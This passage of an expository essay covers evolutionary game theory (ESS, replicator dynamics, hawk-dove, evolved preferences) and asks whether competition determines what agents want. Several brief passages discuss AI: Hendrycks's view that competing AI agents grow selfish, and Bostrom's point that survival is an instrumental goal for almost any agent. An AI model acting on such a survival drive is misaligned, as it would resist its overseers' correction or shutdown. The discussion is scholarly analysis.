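# Evolutionary game theory and whether competition explains the goals of intelligent agents

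## Fitness, strategies and goals

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. Biologists developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, largely to explain how animals fight, and economists and philosophers have since used it to study fairness, language and social norms. Ordinary game theory studies what players with given preferences would rationally choose. In evolutionary game theory, individuals carry behaviours without needing to choose them, the more successful behaviours leave more copies, and theorists calculate which ones remain.

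The reasoning behind evolutionary game theory predates the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces it to the geneticist R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 tried to explain why many species produce about as many males as females. This happens even in species such as elephant seals, where most males never mate. Fisher measured a parent's success by its number of grandchildren. When females outnumber males, the average male leaves more descendants than the average female, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren. When males outnumber females, parents who produce daughters have more. The ratio therefore settles at one to one. The seals don't aim for this ratio, and Fisher's argument doesn't require them to.

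Some creatures have aims, and machines may come to have something like them. Writers disagree about whether competition, if it determines which agents survive, also determines what they want. Some think it largely does. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, for instance, argues from natural selection that competing AI agents will tend to become selfish. Others reply that selection acts on what agents do and leaves their ultimate aims open. Both sides use terms from evolutionary theory, such as "fitness", "strategy" and "payoff", which have narrower meanings there than in ordinary speech.

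### When natural selection occurs

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ from one another, different kinds of individuals survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents pass the differences on to their offspring. Where all three hold, the make-up of the population will change.

Lewontin first worded the last condition to require that fitness itself be heritable. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) gives a simple case where this is too strict. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average even if height no longer affects reproduction by then. Only the trait needs to be heritable, and Lewontin later reworded the condition to require just that. Variation,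 inheritance and differential fitness are now called the Lewontin conditions.

Lewontin pointed out that natural selection can work through genetic or cultural inheritance, so long as offspring resemble their parents. Selection also does not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, they are under natural selection, although neither takes anything from the other. So "competition", in the sense that matters for selection, can mean no more than a difference in growth rates.

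Selection can act on things that are not alive and have no goals, such as RNA molecules. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA in a solution with the enzyme that copies it and the building blocks for new copies. Copying errors produced mutants. When the experimenters added a chemical that hinders RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The molecules met all the conditions for selection.

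Selection can also favour a variant within cells but oppose it among organisms. In one mould that Lewontin discusses, a mutant particle inside the cell multiplies at the expense of the normal particle, but an organism carrying only the mutant particle dies. Anyone who predicts what competition will produce therefore has to specify which entities are competing.

Fitness is the rate at which a type leaves copies of itself compared with other types. This rate depends on how quickly individuals reproduce as well as how many offspring they have. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both reproduce by splitting in two, one daily and the other every second day. Every individual of either type has two offspring, but starting from one individual each, after ten days there are 1,024 of the first type and 32 of the second.

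### Payoffs and evolutionary stability

In an evolutionary game, the fitness of a type depends on which types it meets. Theorists record this in a payoff table that looks like those of ordinary game theory, where a payoff measures how much a player values an outcome. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) instead defines a payoff as the change in an individual's expected number of offspring that results from using a strategy.

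*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973), the paper that made this way of thinking widely known, is about why animals hold back in fights. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers but don't attack when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. In the early 1970s, the accepted explanation was that unrestrained fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price doubted that selection between groups was strong enough to produce this behavior, and asked whether restraint might benefit the individual animal.

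Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each possible pairing of five strategies. "Hawk" always fights dangerously until it is injured or the opponent retreats. "Mouse" never fights dangerously and flees from anyone who does. "Bully" attacks but backs down if the opponent fights back. "Retaliator" fights dangerously only in reply, and "Prober-Retaliator" does the same but occasionally attacks unprovoked. A win earned 60 points and a serious injury lost 100, with small adjustments for scratches and for time saved. Hawk averaged 80 points against Mouse but −19.5 against other Hawks, while Mouse averaged 19.5 against Hawks. Mouse could therefore invade a population of Hawks. Maynard Smith and Price noted that Hawk would become stable if a single dangerous blow caused serious injury nine times in ten instead of one time in ten.

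To make "stable" precise they introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. Write E(I, J) for the expected payoff to an individual who plays I against an opponent who plays J. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, one of these holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I)
- E(I, I) = E(J, I), and also E(I, J) > E(J, J)

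While the newcomer J is rare, almost every opponent plays I, so J dies out if I does better against I than J does. If the two do equally well against I, J's numbers may drift upwards by chance until J-players begin to meet each other. The second line covers that case by requiring I to do better against J than J does against itself.

In 1973, Maynard Smith and Price counted Retaliator as an ESS, while noting that Mouse did equally well against it. Strictly speaking, Retaliator does not meet the definition, because each strategy earns 29 points against itself and 29 against the other, so they tie on both conditions. They tie because neither ever strikes first, so when only these two are present, a Retaliator never has occasion to hit back. This matters for the question about goals because two different inner rules produce the same conduct, and selection cannot favor either rule until something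 else, such as a Hawk, makes them behave differently.

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is related to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium when played against itself, but not every such equilibrium is an ESS, because a Nash equilibrium allows ties that let a rival strategy drift in. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no ESS, and others have several. Maynard Smith and Parker report that Gale and Eaves found a second stable outcome among the five strategies of 1973, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. Which outcome a species reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved, so even for behaviour, knowing that competition is at work may not be enough to predict the result.

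### The replicator equation

The ESS definition describes a resting place and leaves out how a population gets there. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied the motion. Their equation, which later writers call the replicator dynamics, is

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ [F(i|s) − F(s|s)]

Here sᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, and s is the list of every strategy's share. The rate at which strategy i's share changes is dsᵢ/dt. F(i|s) is the fitness of strategy i when the population is in state s, and F(s|s) is the population's average fitness in that state. The equation means that a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average, and shrinks when its fitness is below average.

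To derive the replicator equation, suppose each type's population grows exponentially at its own rate. The total population then grows at the average of those rates, weighted by each type's share of the total. A type's share is its number divided by the total, and differentiating that fraction gives the share multiplied by the difference between the type's growth rate and the average. Taylor and Jonker get the equation by replacing growth rate with fitness.

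Only differences in fitness appear in the brackets, so a benefit that falls equally on every type does not affect which one spreads. Because the brackets are multiplied by sᵢ, a type that is absent stays absent, however fit it would have been. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under this equation, a population made up entirely of cooperators stays that way, but if there are even a few defectors, they take over.

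Taylor and Jonker offered two interpretations of the equation. Individuals may have offspring who use the same strategy, or they may switch to strategies that are doing well. Karl Schlag gave an exact version of the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that the same dynamics arise if each player looks at another player picked at random and, if that player earned more, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The second interpretation lets a theory built for animals cover firms or customs, but it makes a different assumption about minds. Players who copy those who earned more already respond to payoffs in some way, whereas offspring that merely inherit a behaviour do not.

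Taylor and Jonker proved that, apart from certain borderline cases, a population disturbed slightly from an ESS will return to it. They also showed that the converse is false by constructing a three-strategy game in which the population spirals back to a resting point that is not an ESS. If generations are discrete, the population moves in jumps and can overshoot an ESS and fail to settle. With only two strategies and continuous change, a population returns to a resting point after a small disturbance exactly when that point is an ESS. The best-known game in the subject is of this kind.

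### Hawks and doves

Maynard Smith and Parker simplified animal contests to two strategies. A hawk escalates until it wins or is injured. A dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. Suppose winning adds 2 units of fitness and an injury reduces fitness by 4. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, so each expects (2 − 4)/2 = −1. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains 2 and the dove gets 0. When two doves meet, neither is injured and each wins half the time, so each expects 1.

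| Payoff to: | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

A negative payoff means fewer offspring than the individual would otherwise have had. It is a change added to some background level of reproduction.

Suppose a share p of the population are hawks and everyone meets opponents at random. A hawk then expects −p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 − 3p. A dove expects 1 − p. The hawk's advantage is the difference, 1 − 2p, and the replicator equation becomes

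dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

When hawks are rare (p near zero), a hawk averages almost 2 to a dove's 1, so hawks multiply. When nine in ten are hawks, a hawk averages −0.7 and a dove 0.1, so hawks decline. Hawks and doves do equally well at p = ½. In general, the stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, as long as the prize is the smaller of the two.

That balance can come about in two ways. Half the individuals may be hawks for life and half doves, or every individual may play hawk half the time. The second arrangement meets the definition of an ESS. Against opponents who play hawk half the time, every strategy earns 0.5, so any mutant ties on the first test. The resident strategy passes the second test because, against a mutant that plays hawk with probability q, it earns 2(q − ½)² more than the mutant earns against itself, and this is positive for every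 q except ½.

When a share p of the population are hawks, the average payoff is 1 − 2p². As hawks invade a population of doves, the average falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 at the stable mix, where hawks and doves earn the same. Hawks do better than doves at every step of the invasion, but partly by making doves worse off, and once hawks are common they impose the same losses on each other. If the population starts as all hawks, the average rises from −1 to 0.5. Selection can therefore raise or lower average fitness, and the replicator equation contains no term that pushes it up.

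The result can be worse than in this example. The University of Kentucky's teaching page *Hawks & Doves* has an example with a prize of 10 and an injury cost of 5. Hawks then do better than doves at every frequency and take over the population. Average fitness falls from 5 in an all-dove population to 2.5 in an all-hawk population, the lowest value that any mixture of the two could give.

Small changes in the set-up can undo the damage, however. Suppose that in every contest one contestant arrives first, and both know which. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that the half-and-half mix is then no longer stable, but a rule such as "escalate if you were first, retreat if you were second" is. With the numbers above, a population following this rule never fights and again earns an average of 1. The reverse rule, under which latecomers win, is just as stable if arriving first gives no advantage in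 strength and makes the prize no more valuable. Who meets whom also matters. In simulations by Martin Nowak and Robert May, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players of the prisoner's dilemma interacted only with neighbours on a grid, and for some payoffs cooperators survived indefinitely alongside defectors.

### Rules of behaviour

The strategies called "hawk" and "dove" are rules for behaviour, although their names suggest a fierce character and a mild one. Maynard Smith and Price define a strategy as a set of rules that gives the probability of each move, depending on what has happened so far in the contest. *The Basic Model*, a chapter of Maynard Smith's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982), goes further and equates a strategy with a phenotype, an observable characteristic of an organism, such as the age at which an animal first reproduces or the growth form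 of a plant. By this definition, a tree that grows tall and shades its neighbours is playing a strategy.

So a player in these models does not have to want the prize, or anything else. The payoff of 2 is a fact about descendants, and would be the same whether the animal fought from hunger or rage, or was a machine with no feelings. *Conclusions* (Maynard Smith, 1996), the closing remarks to a meeting of biologists and human scientists, compares economics with biology. Economists assume that people are rational and maximise "utility", which is hard to define or measure. Biologists have a process, natural selection, and a quantity, expected offspring, and can often leave open what goes on inside the animal.

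What an animal can perceive limits the rules it can follow. Maynard Smith gives the example of an early model of digger wasps, which predicted their behaviour badly because it assumed that a wasp knows whether another wasp is using the same burrow. Wasps do not know this, and once the modellers allowed for that, the predictions were good. The modellers had to correct their assumption about the wasp's information, but they did not need a theory of what wasps desire.

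Evolutionary game theory does not depend on psychology, so one equation can cover RNA, trees and deer. For the same reason, a result about which strategy is stable is, by itself, only about behavior. Inferring what an agent wants requires a further premise about how wants produce behavior. One family of models supplies this premise by treating preferences themselves as the trait that evolves.

### Terminal and instrumental goals

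An agent may want something for its own sake (a terminal goal) or because it serves another goal (an instrumental goal). *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents, calls terminal goals "final goals" and gives filing tax returns as an example of an instrumental one. Hardly anyone has a drive to file them, but most people do because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of nearly everything else they care about.

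The distinction matters because agents with different terminal goals can share instrumental ones. Bostrom's main example is survival. An agent may value its continued existence for its own sake, as most people do, or it may place no value on existing and still try to survive because that helps it pursue its goal. An observer who saw only that both agents avoid danger could not tell which of them valued survival for its own sake. Fitness is different from both kinds of goal. An agent might conceivably have the terminal goal of leaving copies of itself, but a high payoff in the hawk–dove table is not evidence that it does.

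Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any terminal goal. If intelligence and terminal goals were the orthogonal (perpendicular) axes of a graph, nearly every point on it would represent a possible agent. One of his examples is an artificial intelligence, as capable as one likes, whose only fundamental aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

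Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, not wisdom or rationality in the richer sense some philosophers use. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, since the man could still be an excellent planner and would then count as intelligent.

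The words "almost" and "in principle" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also does not imply that building a highly intelligent agent with a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, not about which ones will exist. Bostrom notes that an intelligent alien that evolved might be expected to have motives typical of evolved creatures, such as those concerning food, injury, predators or offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake. The thesis is compatible with competition making some terminal goals common and others very rare. Whether competition does this depends on how the process that produces agents links their goals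 to their behavior, and their behavior to the number of copies they leave.

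## What selection favours and what an organism wants

An organism's goals, if it has any, need not match the reason its behaviour spread. Some freshwater plankton, for example, move up and down in the water each day. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that they respond mainly to light, but that the behaviour probably spread because it helps them avoid predators. The plankton's "goal" might therefore mean the behaviour's function, an as-if goal or a represented goal.

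A behaviour's function is the effect that caused it to spread, which for the plankton is probably safety from predators. Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about its design and history, namely that it spread because it did something better than the alternatives. The number of offspring one individual has does not show whether that claim is true.

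An as-if goal is one that a biologist ascribes to an organism or gene to explain a trait. Worker honeybees eat the eggs that other workers lay, and a biologist may say they do this because they want the hive to raise the queen's offspring instead. Okasha points out that a bee's nervous system is too simple, and its behaviour too rigid, for this to be literally true. The biologist is using "want" to describe the behaviour's function.

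A represented goal is a state of affairs that an agent represents internally and acts to bring about. Terminal and instrumental goals are both represented goals. It is hard to tell from the outside whether an agent has such a goal, because simple mechanisms can produce clever-looking behaviour. For example, Portia spiders seem to study a route before setting off, then make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments showed that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision.

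The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a stricter test, using rats that have learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter makes the food unattractive to the rat and watches whether it keeps pressing, which would show that it presses out of habit, or stops, which would show that it was pressing to get the food. Dickinson argues that rats pass this test. Okasha thinks observed behaviour usually fits many possible goals, so finding out which one an animal has requires looking at what goes on inside it.

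### Selfish genes and unified organisms

Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) popularised describing genes as if they had goals. A gene spreads if its effects lead to more copies of it, whether or not they benefit the organism that carries it. In a later passage, Dawkins wrote that genes act as if striving to maximise their own survival but "do not really 'strive'". *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* (Lehmann, Alger and Weibull, 2015) opens with this passage.

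The metaphor is most useful where a gene and its carrier do not benefit from the same things. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm carrying the Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer working sperm than others, which does not benefit them, but every surviving sperm carries the X. A biologist who assumed that all of the fly's traits served its reproduction would struggle to explain this.

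Genetic selfishness also differs from selfishness in the everyday sense. Suppose a gene makes a mother love her child for the child's own sake. The child probably carries a copy, so the gene may spread. The gene is as selfish as any other in Dawkins's sense, even though the mother's love is sincere.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha asks when it makes sense to treat evolved things as agents. Wilson's review reports that Okasha accepts treating organisms this way, such as a cactus that "uses" its spines for defence, but is much warier of treating natural selection itself as an agent. Even for organisms, Okasha requires what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that the organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. A fly with sperm-killing genes partly lacks this unity. So does an ant infected with a liver fluke, a parasite that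 makes the ant climb a blade of grass each evening, where a sheep may eat it.

Wilson objects that almost no organism would meet the condition if it were strict, since genes within an organism conflict in many species. If unity is a matter of degree, the condition gives less guidance about when to switch from talking about organisms to talking about genes. Others, including Godfrey-Smith, dislike this whole way of talking, and he has accused biologists who use it of "Darwinian paranoia". Veit's *Agential thinking* recounts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's complaint that Godfrey-Smith gave neither illuminating examples nor an extended argument.

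### When behaviour looks like maximising

Even a perfectly unified organism may not behave as if maximising its fitness. According to Wilson, Okasha found no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness. Jonathan Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends looking for principles that hold under particular conditions.

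Lehmann and colleagues worked out some of these conditions. They modelled a population spread over a very large number of patches, each with room for the same number of adults. Neighbours interact and breed, and some of their offspring move to other patches. A strategy is "uninvadable" if the descendants of any single mutant are certain to die out. Lehmann and colleagues then asked whether there is a goal that would lead individuals to exactly the uninvadable strategies if each freely chose what best served that goal, given what the others did.

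If everyone mixes at random, each individual behaves as if it were maximising its own payoff. If offspring tend to stay at home, neighbours are often relatives, and the textbook proposal is that an individual acts as if it were maximising its own fitness plus that of its neighbours, weighted by how closely related they are. Lehmann and colleagues constructed an example with two individuals per patch in which this fails. When few offspring migrate, agents with that goal would not settle on the strategy that no mutant can invade. With other parameter values, they would settle on a strategy that mutants could invade. A goal with fixed weights does not generally capture a mutant's success, because that success depends on how many relatives surround the mutant over many generations, which selection can alter.

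A goal does exist when selection is weak, meaning that the interaction has only a small effect on survival or reproduction. For two neighbours it is

u(x, y) = (1 − λ)(1 − r) π(x, y) + (1 − λ) r π(x, x) + λ(1 − r) [π(x, y) − π(y, x)]

Here x is the individual's own strategy, y is its neighbour's, and π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y. The term r is relatedness, and λ measures how strongly neighbours compete for the same breeding places. The individual behaves as if it cared about its own payoff, about what it would get if its neighbour played the same strategy, and about doing better than its neighbour. In one version of the model, if half of all offspring migrate, r is 1/3 and λ is 1/7, so the weights on these three concerns are about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.10, respectively. If all offspring migrate, only the individual's own payoff counts.

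So competition can produce behaviour that looks partly selfish, partly principled and partly spiteful. But Lehmann and colleagues note that different goals can produce the same behaviour. Animals that behaved exactly as the formula predicts might have goals other than the ones it describes, or no goals at all.

### Sweet taste and contraception

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made a more basic objection to treating fitness as an organism's goal. They wrote, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Selection cannot adjust an individual's behaviour to its current situation. A trait that helped enough ancestors becomes common, and their descendants act on it whether or not it still helps.

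In *Adaptation Executors*, Yudkowsky and Grognor apply this to taste. Human taste buds do not track fitness. If they did, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. A taste for sugar and fat suits an environment where calories are scarce, and it persists where they are plentiful.

This is good evidence that taste does not track fitness, but weaker evidence about what people want. Someone who wanted only to leave descendants might still have tastes suited to an earlier environment. They might also overeat because they underestimated the harm. Those who think organisms maximise fitness can say that organisms pursue the fitness they *expect*, and that their expectations are sometimes wrong.

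Contraception is a better test because a mistake about the facts can't explain it. People who take the pill know what it does and usually take it for that reason. They are deliberately preventing the outcome that made sexual desire advantageous to their ancestors. If they were maximising expected fitness, knowing that the pill prevents pregnancy would make them stop taking it.

One reply is that contraception can increase fitness, since parents with fewer children can give each of them more. This may well be true of some planned families. But if people choose to have no children, the defender would have to claim that they help their relatives' children enough to make up for it. And a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, and few men try to do this.

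Many people do want children very much, and for their own sake. But wanting sex, wanting to raise a child and wanting to spread one's genes are separate desires. Someone can have either of the first two without the third, as adoptive parents show.

### Why not simply want descendants?

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that an agent that wants only to leave descendants will leave the most if it understands the world perfectly. If it does not, selection will generally favour agents that also want other things, such as food.

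In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent comes across an option, such as food, and either accepts or rejects it. The agent succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce. Its chance of success is p if it accepts and q if it rejects, so the best policy is to accept whenever p is greater than q. The agent doesn't know p or q, so it estimates each from a rough signal. The model assumes that it must use the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate, even if some kinds of signal are much less reliable than others.

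Let δ be the agent's estimate of p − q. Suppose it values success at 1, failure at 0, and the act of eating at some amount y. It will then eat whenever y + δ is greater than zero. An agent that cares only about surviving and reproducing has y = 0. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of y that maximises success satisfies

E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0

The agent should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are equally good on average. Suppose eating is usually better when the agent is undecided. A mutant that likes food slightly more will then make better choices and leave more offspring. Selection will keep favouring a greater liking for food until this advantage disappears. Having no such liking is best only if the agent's borderline judgements are already right on average.

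In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about q is random noise between 0 and 1, which it treats as accurate. When the agent thinks the two options are equal, eating succeeds 1/2 of the time on average and not eating succeeds 1/3 of the time. The best value of y is 1/3. With no liking for food (y = 0), the agent succeeds 50% of the time, the same as if it always ate. With y = 1/3, it succeeds about 52.5% of the time. An agent that knew both probabilities would succeed 55.6% of the time.

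Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it is much harder for selection to improve an agent's beliefs than to shape its desires. Some people like carrots more than others, and selection can act on that difference however complicated the benefits of carrots are. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health would require a far more elaborate brain. Individuals also cannot learn such things quickly enough from experience. Nobody has enough children to discover by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births, and even many generations of plenty do not rule out a famine next year.

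Other facts, such as where the animals are this season, change too quickly for inherited tastes to track, but a hunter can find them out. It therefore makes sense for selection to leave people with a fairly fixed desire for food and a flexible ability to get it. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* points out that hunger evolved, but nobody inherited a specific instinct for opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese.

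Oddly, this means the strength of a desire need not match the importance of its object. If people like sex and know that courtship leads to it, they don't need a separate liking for courtship, however important courtship is to reproduction. The strength of a desire depends instead on how the agent would misjudge borderline cases without it.

Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal bite but is otherwise uneventful, while a poisonous mushroom kills two in a thousand of those who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but most people who eat it learn to avoid it. The traveller learns nothing from a safe crossing and keeps going back until a snake bites. A fear that persists despite apparently safe experience is therefore more useful for snakes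 than for mushrooms.

They also argue that a desire can usefully depend on what is in front of the agent. A hunter probably knows more about the dangers of today's hunt than about the long-term value of a meal. Selection may then favour a moderate liking for steak in general, plus discomfort at leaving an available steak uneaten. That would encourage people to eat the food they have without making them hunt recklessly. It would also help explain why nuts are easier to resist in the cupboard than on the table.

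Samuelson and Swinkels use a simple model in which the agent makes one choice, other agents don't affect the result, and selection reaches the best available desires. They show how intermediate goals could evolve, but their examples about snakes and steak are plausible applications of the model more than tests of it. Still, their argument explains how eating can serve reproduction even if the agent wants it for its own sake and has never wanted it as a means.

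The argument also depends on the agents' ignorance. As agents understand the world better, these extra desires become less useful for fitness, and with perfect understanding they reduce it. But learning more does not remove the desires, just as a nutritionist can know exactly what cake does to the body and still like it.

### Can selection correct mistaken values?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) ties values more closely to fitness. Heylighen uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that reject bad actions before they can kill the organism. Taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a bitter berry that might have poisoned and killed it, and so partly stands in for natural selection. Heylighen concludes that an organism's instinctive values are an "internal representation of the fitness demands imposed by natural selection".

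Heylighen accepts that these mechanisms sometimes fail, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet. But natural selection removes organisms that systematically make such mistakes, and over time it has added mechanisms that compensate for the weaknesses of older ones. For example, pain makes an animal withdraw from thorns, while an animal with foresight can recognise a thorn bush and avoid the pain. In his account, many such mechanisms work side by side, and nothing combines them into a single score.

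Much of this fits with Samuelson and Swinkels, who also treat tastes as stand-ins for fitness. Bitter things were poisonous often enough for an aversion to bitterness to spread. The word "representation" is a difficulty, though, because an animal that spits out a bitter berry need not have any idea of poison or descendants. Fitness explains why the aversion exists, but people dislike the taste itself, so a bitter pill still tastes bad to someone who knows it is harmless.

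Heylighen's account leads him to expect that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, lack any inherent drive to preserve themselves or dominate others, because they did not evolve by surviving and reproducing on their own. Users select them for usefulness, which he thinks makes them submissive. The lack of selection for survival removes one possible source of such a drive, but it leaves the instrumental reason for survival that Bostrom described, which applies to agents however they acquired their goals.

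Heylighen also rejects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In his view, an intelligence without a rich set of values could not pick out what matters from an enormous number of possibilities, and no computer could calculate a realistic utility function covering them all. If so, intelligent agents need many rough guides to what is relevant. But the same guides can serve different terminal goals. Knowing the tides, for example, would help both a fisherman and someone who wanted only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

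His claim that selection removes systematic mistakes is strongest when the environment stays the same for a long time. Even then, the Lewontin conditions must hold, and a habit that a doctor would call a serious error, such as eating too much sugar, may reduce survival and reproduction only slightly, since much of the damage to health comes after people have had their children.

Selection also corrects such mismatches slowly. If one of two types has a constant advantage s per generation, the replicator equation for its share p becomes dp/dt = s p(1 − p). With a 1% advantage, the type takes about 920 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 99%, or roughly 23,000 years for humans at 25 years per generation. Even a 10% advantage takes about 2,300 years. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, less than three generations ago, so selection has had little time to act on its effects.

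People can learn much faster than this, but what they learn depends on what they already find rewarding. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two levels, a fast learning process that may be misguided and a slow outer process, such as death or reproduction, that constrains it. Someone who discovers where to buy the best cheap cake has learned successfully, judged by taste, but the outer process may take centuries to respond.

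Contraception may eventually change what people want. When sex usually led to children, people who wanted children and people who only wanted sex could have families of similar size, so selection did little to favour one group over the other. Reliable contraception makes them behave differently, much as Retaliator and Mouse behave differently once they meet a Hawk. If the desire for children is heritable, it should now spread. But selection would equally favour a dislike of contraceptives, or a tendency to forget to take them, if either led to as many surviving children.

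## Selection among preferences that others cannot see

Selection can change what people want by acting on what they do, as it would if people who want children came to outnumber people who only want sex. Economists study such changes with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. In these models, each individual inherits a utility function, called its preference type, and acts on it when it meets others. Their actions produce material payoffs, which represent fitness. Types with higher payoffs leave more copies, so the mix of preferences changes in the next generation.

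Utility and payoff can differ widely. A farmer who loves the look of poppies may be delighted with a field of them, but only grain would help the farmer raise children. The farmer's taste affects selection only by influencing which crop the farmer plants.

Modellers usually assume that behaviour adjusts much faster than preferences do. As Alger and Weibull explain in their survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2018), individuals in these models first settle into a Nash equilibrium judged by their own utilities. The material payoffs in that equilibrium then slowly change the mix of types. The models therefore contain two games with the same moves, one whose payoffs are the utilities that individuals pursue and a material game whose payoffs determine who multiplies.

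A preference that other players cannot see affects its owner's fitness only through what the owner does. If they can see it, it may also change how they behave, as a known temper or sense of fairness did in Güth and Yaari's example.

### Hidden preferences in a well-mixed population

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) considered a very large population whose members meet in random pairs to play a game with a finite number of moves. A preference type can be any table of utilities for the outcomes, even one very different from the payoff table. When preferences are hidden, players know how common each type is but not which type they have met. Roughly, an outcome is stable if all the types present earn the same average payoff and a few newcomers with other preferences can neither earn more than the residents nor greatly change how the residents behave.

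Dekel and colleagues proved that a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, even if nobody cares about material payoffs. To see why, suppose everyone plays x, and another move y would earn more against x. A type may appear that likes y and always plays it. Its members nearly always meet residents, who can't tell them from anyone else and go on playing x. The newcomers therefore earn more than the residents and spread.

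They also proved that every strict equilibrium, one in which each player would lose by switching, is stable. So selection may not find the best outcome. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. A population in which everybody chooses B is stable. Newcomers who are fond of A would do well with each other, but they hardly ever meet, and they earn nothing with residents. (If preferences were visible, newcomers could choose A only with each other, and B would no longer be stable.)

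In the prisoner's dilemma, the same result means that everybody defects. The result is about behavior, so it doesn't show that selection makes people selfish under these conditions. Someone who defects may want the payoff, may enjoy seeing the other player lose, or may just like the label "defect". Economists still often describe the winner as *Homo oeconomicus*, an agent who wants only its own material payoff.

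Alger and Weibull use the A-or-B game to show that *Homo oeconomicus* can fail to be stable even here. If everybody chooses A, an agent that maximises its payoff and an agent that always prefers A both earn 2. Their definition of stability requires residents to earn strictly more than newcomers, so a tie is not enough.

### Meeting one's own type

People rarely meet at random. They deal more with relatives, neighbours and colleagues, who are more likely than strangers to share their values. Assortativity (σ) is the probability that an agent of a given type meets another agent of that type, minus the probability that an agent of a different type meets an agent of that type. When a type is very rare, σ is the chance that one of its members meets another.

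Between siblings, σ can be ½. Suppose each child takes its values from one randomly chosen parent, and a new set of values is very rare. A child with the new values almost certainly has one parent who holds them and one who doesn't, so each of its siblings has an even chance of sharing them.

Alger and Weibull (2013) give another example in *Homo Moralis*. Suppose a teacher changes the business ethics of 40 students in a class of 100, and each student has a 50% chance of finding a business partner within the class. Each of the 40 then has about a one in five chance of partnering with another of the 40, even if such people are a tiny share of all graduates.

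Alger and Weibull asked which hidden preferences would survive when σ can be anything from 0 to 1. Their answer was a type they call *homo moralis*, whose utility function is

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y. The first term is the agent's payoff given what the other player does. The second is the payoff the agent would get if the other player also played x. Alger and Weibull compare this second term to Kant's rule of acting only as one could wish everyone to act. The weight κ is the agent's degree of morality. At κ = 0 the agent is *Homo oeconomicus*, and at κ = 1 it does whatever would be best if everybody did it.

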